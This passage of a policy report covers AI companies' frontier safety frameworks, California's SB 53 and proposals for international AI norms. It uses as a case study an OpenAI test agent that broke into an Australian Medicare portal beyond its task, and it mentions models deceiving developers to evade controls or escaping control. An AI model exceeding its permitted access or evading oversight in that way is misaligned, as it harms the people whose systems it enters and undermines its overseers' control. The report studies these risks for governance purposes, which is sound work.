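| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver (June 2024) | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 (February 2025) | Technology Innovation Institute |
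| Canada | Cohere (February 2025) | |
| France | | Mistral |

METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing AI rules or Samsung's framework for on-device AI as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also counts eight missing frameworks, including those of all three Chinese signatories.

The dates are the best evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. Six companies published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and it is hard to see why so many would have chosen that month without the pledge. The pledge did not prompt the first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had published theirs before signing. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the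 pledge.

The latest check covers only two of the eight companies without a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, says that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published one. If none of the other six has published one since December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies still have a framework.

Z.ai, a major developer, is among the companies whose frameworks are missing. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

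Chinese companies have other obligations. Providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic safety pledge in December 2024. However, Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules mainly address content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. Z.ai is therefore regulated despite having no framework, but outsiders have no published threshold to hold it to.

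### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them and organises its decisions. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

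Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often refer to "severe" or "acceptable" risks but include no way to measure them. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and had little beyond plans for more research to address a model escaping its developers' control.

Internal checks were also weak. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. In banks and power companies, risk executives and auditors can object when a profitable decision looks unsafe. A threshold offers much less protection if the staff who want to release a model also decide whether the model has reached it.

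The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the criteria come from a proposal that SaferAI helped to write. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most could improve a lot by copying each other's practices.

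Many of the frameworks also omit at least part of the central Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a release in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contained both, those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published a plan that covered the whole promise.

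Even these conditions are often loosely worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company can therefore follow such a framework without ever pausing. The researchers also found that it is unclear who makes the final decision.

### Whether a framework changed a decision

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows its framework, because the important tests and meetings happen inside the company. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of Google, OpenAI and xAI as in progress, but it relies partly on the companies' own answers.

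*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company let an independent reviewer read internal documents, interview staff and report whether the company followed its own safety framework. A favourable review would not show that the framework itself was adequate. Reviews cost money and could expose trade secrets, but banks and cloud companies already accept such reviews of their security. Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews by 2025.

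Without reviews, the best evidence is what a company does when a model comes close to a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's own threshold for helping to make weapons such as biological ones. It therefore launched the model with better protection for its weights and stronger defences against prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

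The framework had linked these precautions to the threshold in advance, so it probably affected how Anthropic released the model. It did not stop the release, and the public record does not show whether it caused a delay. Anthropic could also adopt the precautions while still selling the model, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if it had to choose between precautions and sales.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. This cost the company immediate sales, but it could have made the same decision without a framework, for fear of lawsuits or a government response. In June it released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. The US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute, although Anthropic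 had considered it safe enough to sell.

### Promises that weakened under competition

The clearest change in the other direction came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems. The argument is that if the most careful developer stops alone, others will build the same model with fewer precautions, and the careful developer will lose influence over how the technology develops.

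This argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not remove the danger if its competitors were only months behind. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. If a company will pause only when its rivals do, the promise no longer restrains anyone in a race, which is the situation it was meant for. METR's policy director worried that giving up clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually, with no single step large enough to cause alarm.

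The Future of Life Institute reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. All four companies were among the six whose frameworks had covered both halves of the Seoul promise.

Exceptions of this kind can reinforce each other. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards. A second company's framework then lets it relax its own requirements to match, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same. All three have followed their frameworks, but they now release models under weaker safeguards than their original rules required.

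The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades are the opinions of seven experts. Changes to the companies' frameworks are easier to verify, because the companies publish them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, since models and tests change quickly, and the Seoul text allows companies to change how they meet their commitments. However, that permission is a weak defence for dropping a commitment.

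### From a pledge to California's SB 53

In September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, California made part of the pledge a legal duty. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

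New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for developers of the most advanced models to give regulators a framework.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Companies that signed | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
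| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

The laws apply whether or not a company made a promise, and a company can no longer abandon its framework altogether. In California, it must also publish a justification within 30 days of making a significant change. This requirement addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

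The reporting duties may matter more than the fines, which are small for companies of this size. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to report serious incidents to an outside body. California now requires it to report them. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

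SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on the investigation. Outsiders mostly cannot see whether a company is following its framework, but employees can, so their reports may be the most practical way for a regulator to learn of a violation.

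The main weakness of SB 53 is that each company still writes the framework it has to obey. The law does not set a threshold or require a company to pause, and in the second month after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law may also encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but not for leaving it out. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

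California is well placed to enforce SB 53 against Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all have their headquarters there, but these companies had already published frameworks. Eight Seoul signatories had not, and six of them are based outside the United States. Some may be too small for SB 53 to cover, and California could have the same trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing as Ofcom has had with 4chan.

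## Current proposals for shared global AI norms

California's SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but the reports go to California officials even when the damage is in another country. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a government website in Australia, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The breach is a useful test of current proposals for international AI norms because it crossed a border but did so little harm that the Australian authorities might never have noticed it themselves.

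### The Medicare portal breach

The agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

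The table also includes the dates of the warning to the intelligence agency and the first request for details, both reported by the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs | 54 |
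| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the country's cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity and AI safety officials have all heard | 92 |
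| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. With a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, Australia would have known 26 days earlier. A deadline would not have shortened the first eight weeks, when OpenAI itself had not noticed the breach, or the nine days the warning took to reach all the senior officials. Staff noticed the email after about a day and a half, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and took four more days to pass the news on.

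OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

It is not clear that OpenAI broke any reporting law. SB 53 probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the breach did not obviously make a catastrophe more likely. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that lost the data to report it, and Services Australia did not know about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

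The Australian government plans a national solution. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. None of this is law yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation the government accepted on 10 November, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it has no start date.

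An Australian parliamentary committee went further in October and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such a law would probably work in Australia because OpenAI wants to keep its customers there. A country with a much smaller market would have less influence over OpenAI, even though an agent could break into that country's websites just as easily.

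### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Unlike the OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts, it is binding, but only on states that ratify it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed. The United States signed under the Biden administration and has not ratified the treaty.

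Governments that join the treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies working for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

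The research exemption would probably cover OpenAI's agent. A lawyer could argue that breaking into a health agency's computers during a test threatens privacy, but that would be harder to show if the agent saw no personal records. Either way, the treaty requires governments to report periodically to each other on how they carry it out, but does not require companies to report individual incidents.

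### The United Nations and the one-year deadline

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on civilian AI each year without telling governments what to do. Neither body can require a company to hand over information. The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the experts, while 117 countries voted in favour. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

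At a summit in Barbados the day before, Guterres called on governments to go further and develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Near misses matter because a rule that covers only serious harm could exclude an incident like the Medicare breach, whose direct effects Albanese called minor.

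The call does not oblige anyone to act, and Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so a successor will be in office when the deadline arrives. A General Assembly resolution could set out a framework but could not bind states to it. The Security Council can bind them, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions.

Countries at the Barbados summit also wanted access to AI technology, an aim largely separate from safety rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of specialised AI chips. A framework that only imposes duties on poorer countries may therefore attract less support than one that also gives them access to the technology.

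### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, to help countries share technology, align their rules and standards, and narrow the gap between rich and poor. An action plan published at the same time supports exchanging information about AI safety risks and preparing joint emergency responses, but sets no deadline for companies or governments to report incidents.

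Many governments belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD and could see advantages in a body designed around their needs. The American government sees China's role as a reason to stay out. Its AI strategy, published three days before Li's speech, included a plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. An alert system without the United States would leave out the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

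### International red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI or let AI do. The organisers, who included the French safety centre CeSIA, suggested bans including those on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that could copy themselves without human permission. The campaigners want governments to enforce the bans, but their appeal has no legal force. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

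One suggested red line is the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not release its agent to the public, and the agent read files without disrupting Medicare, so the breach would probably not have crossed that line. A broader ban on AI agents breaking into computers would cover the breach, but without an exception it might also cover security researchers who use agents to test systems with the owner's permission.

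At the Security Council, Secretary-General Guterres again called for talks on a separate, binding treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty, which suggests that a ban can be slow to negotiate when armies want the technology.

### The Paris Call

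A meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Its signatories have since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says that others may still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but omits Japan's Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

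The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Google did sign the ten Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, after a meeting with King Charles III that produced them (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Companies can therefore choose the least demanding of several pledges.

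The Paris signatories promised to work on a common way of evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results. Developers also promised ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, when the Medicare breach happened. This promise is more specific than most, but Kwon had already told Australia's parliament in October that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online improperly, so that change cannot be credited to the Paris Call.

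The wording on incidents is much weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not define "timely" or specify who should receive the warning. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy also list "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not include the word. Neither of the versions that include it specifies who would carry out the verification.

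Governments also promised confidential channels for employees to raise concerns without retaliation. This promise may be the most useful part of the text for an incident like the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so an employee could have warned Australia four weeks before the company did.

### Limits on how capable models may become

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

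perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and *N* is the number of words. If a model gave three words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64, their product is 1/512 and the perplexity is the cube root of 512, or 8. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

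Every company can calculate perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so a limit based on it would be much easier to check than a promise to manage "severe" risks. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. That training can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

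The objection is serious for breaches like the one in Australia, where the danger came from what the agent could do on a network. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers. The companies could add tests of hacking and other skills, but they would then have to agree on several limits and stop each other from training for the tests. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also need approval under competition law.

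### Who would have had to report the breach

The table assumes that each proposal had been in place in June 2026, with OpenAI and the relevant governments taking part.

| Proposal | Who must report | To whom, and how fast | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Nobody | No rule | Other member states could raise it at their conference |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | No rule | None |
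| Guterres's framework | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, though with independent oversight |
| China's organisation | Nobody, on the published plans | Information exchange without a deadline | None |
| Red lines | Nobody, unless governments add a reporting duty | Undecided | Probably none, since the breach crossed no suggested line |
| Paris Call | Nobody strictly, though signatories favour sharing | Governments or other companies, in "timely" fashion | Criticism |
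| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody | No rule | None |
| Australia's planned law | The AI company | The Australian government, "rapidly" | Significant penalties |

None of the international proposals would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Australia. Only the planned national law would do so, and it would not require warnings to other countries. Guterres's framework could require them if governments added a reporting duty, but they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, when the reporting period begins and who receives the report.

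### Comparing the designs

A short list of prohibitions is easy to explain and leaves everything else to national law. It suits acts that almost every government opposes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. But it does little to prevent harm that nobody intended. OpenAI had not told its agent to hack Medicare, so a ban would have given the company another reason to prevent the breach, and perhaps also to hide it.

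Shared testing and incident alerts deal better with accidents. Nuclear safety offers a precedent for the alerts. The Soviet Union was slow to warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, and within five months governments agreed on a treaty that requires a state to notify others promptly if radiation from an accident could reach them. An AI version would need an extra step, because a company usually learns of an incident before its government does. The company would tell a contact point in its home state, which would pass the warning to the affected country. Warning the affected country directly would be faster and would still work if the home government preferred to keep quiet.

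Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept each other's checks. The EU and the United States do this with inspections of medicine factories, which spares manufacturers a second inspection. If Canada accepted a British safety test of an AI model, the developer would not have to repeat it and Canada would need fewer specialists. Each side has to trust the other's standards, so an arrangement that worked between Britain and Canada would be hard to repeat between the United States and China.

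Technical standards are less visible but could spread further. Engineers could agree on how to record an agent's actions, classify an incident or describe a test, and governments could cite the resulting standards in their laws. World trade rules already encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. A common log format might have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, and a standard list of emergency contacts would have kept the warning out of a public inbox. However, companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and experts cannot settle political questions such as how much risk is acceptable.

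Only a treaty with inspection would let outsiders check what companies do in private. International inspectors already visit chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. AI inspectors could visit large data centres, which are hard to hide, and ask for records of training runs. Models would be harder to inspect because people can copy and move them, and companies' and governments' fear of espionage would be another obstacle. Inspectors might not have found the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's own staff found only by going back through billions of runs. Inspection seems better suited to checking compliance with a limit on training than to finding a single incident.

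Alerts therefore seem the best place to start. Countries could adopt them without agreeing on values or on the right level of risk, and every country would benefit from receiving them. Companies would bear most of the cost, and OpenAI has said it would accept such a duty in Australia.

### Objections and replies

One argument against any global norm is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work. California and New York have set different deadlines for reporting incidents, so researchers will be able to compare the results. A single global rule would end such comparisons. It would also be harder to correct, because many governments would have to agree to the change. The EU, by contrast, needed only eight months to postpone its rules on high-risk AI. Voters can also replace a parliament that regulates badly, but not a UN conference. Democracies disagree about whether police should use facial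 recognition, and a global norm on the subject would overrule some of them.

This is a good argument against detailed global rules on how people may use AI. It is weaker against incident alerts, which leave each country free to decide what to do with the information. The democratic argument also supports shared norms, because Australians had no say in how a Californian company tested an agent that could reach their government's computers, and Australian law had little influence on the test.

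Critics also expect global norms to be only as strong as the least willing participant will accept. In the Paris Call, for example, developers promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and four of the most important potential signatories still stayed away. A weak norm can also become an excuse to delay a stricter law, as critics said of the AI ethics principles. The usual reply is that a norm should be a minimum that countries can exceed. The OECD's privacy guidelines worked this way, and Europe still passed much stronger laws. But the guidelines took decades to succeed, and AI companies release new models every few months.

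The fear of censorship is harder to answer. China's rules for chatbots treat politically unwelcome answers as a safety problem, so a broad global duty to make AI "safe" could give governments an excuse to suppress criticism. Human rights groups similarly warned that repressive states could use the cooperation rules in the UN's 2024 cybercrime treaty to pursue dissidents. Negotiators could reduce the danger by limiting an AI agreement to events such as break-ins, model theft and AI agents escaping their operators' control, and by excluding what chatbots say. Even then, an alert about an unrepaired flaw would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service, so alerts should go to the victim first and to other governments only after the victim has fixed the flaw.

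The American government is the largest practical obstacle to shared AI norms. Bloomberg reported that President Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In September 2025 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The administration worries that global rules would slow American companies while China evaded them. In September 2026 Trump got technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The same report describes executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown and the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposing one.

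Guterres replies that isolated voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if nobody can verify them and some companies ignore them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its own promise to pause. Anyone who fears that a rival will cheat should prefer a rule with credible checks on everyone to self-regulation. But those checks don't exist, and creating them would require the United States to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable companies.

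Agreeing to share alerts would require far less of Washington. The American government would presumably want to know quickly if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital, and it could get a promise of such alerts only by promising the same in return. Other governments could also start without the United States by writing a common reporting duty into their own laws, since the large American developers want to sell in their markets. Britain hopes to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, though it too can make only non-binding promises.
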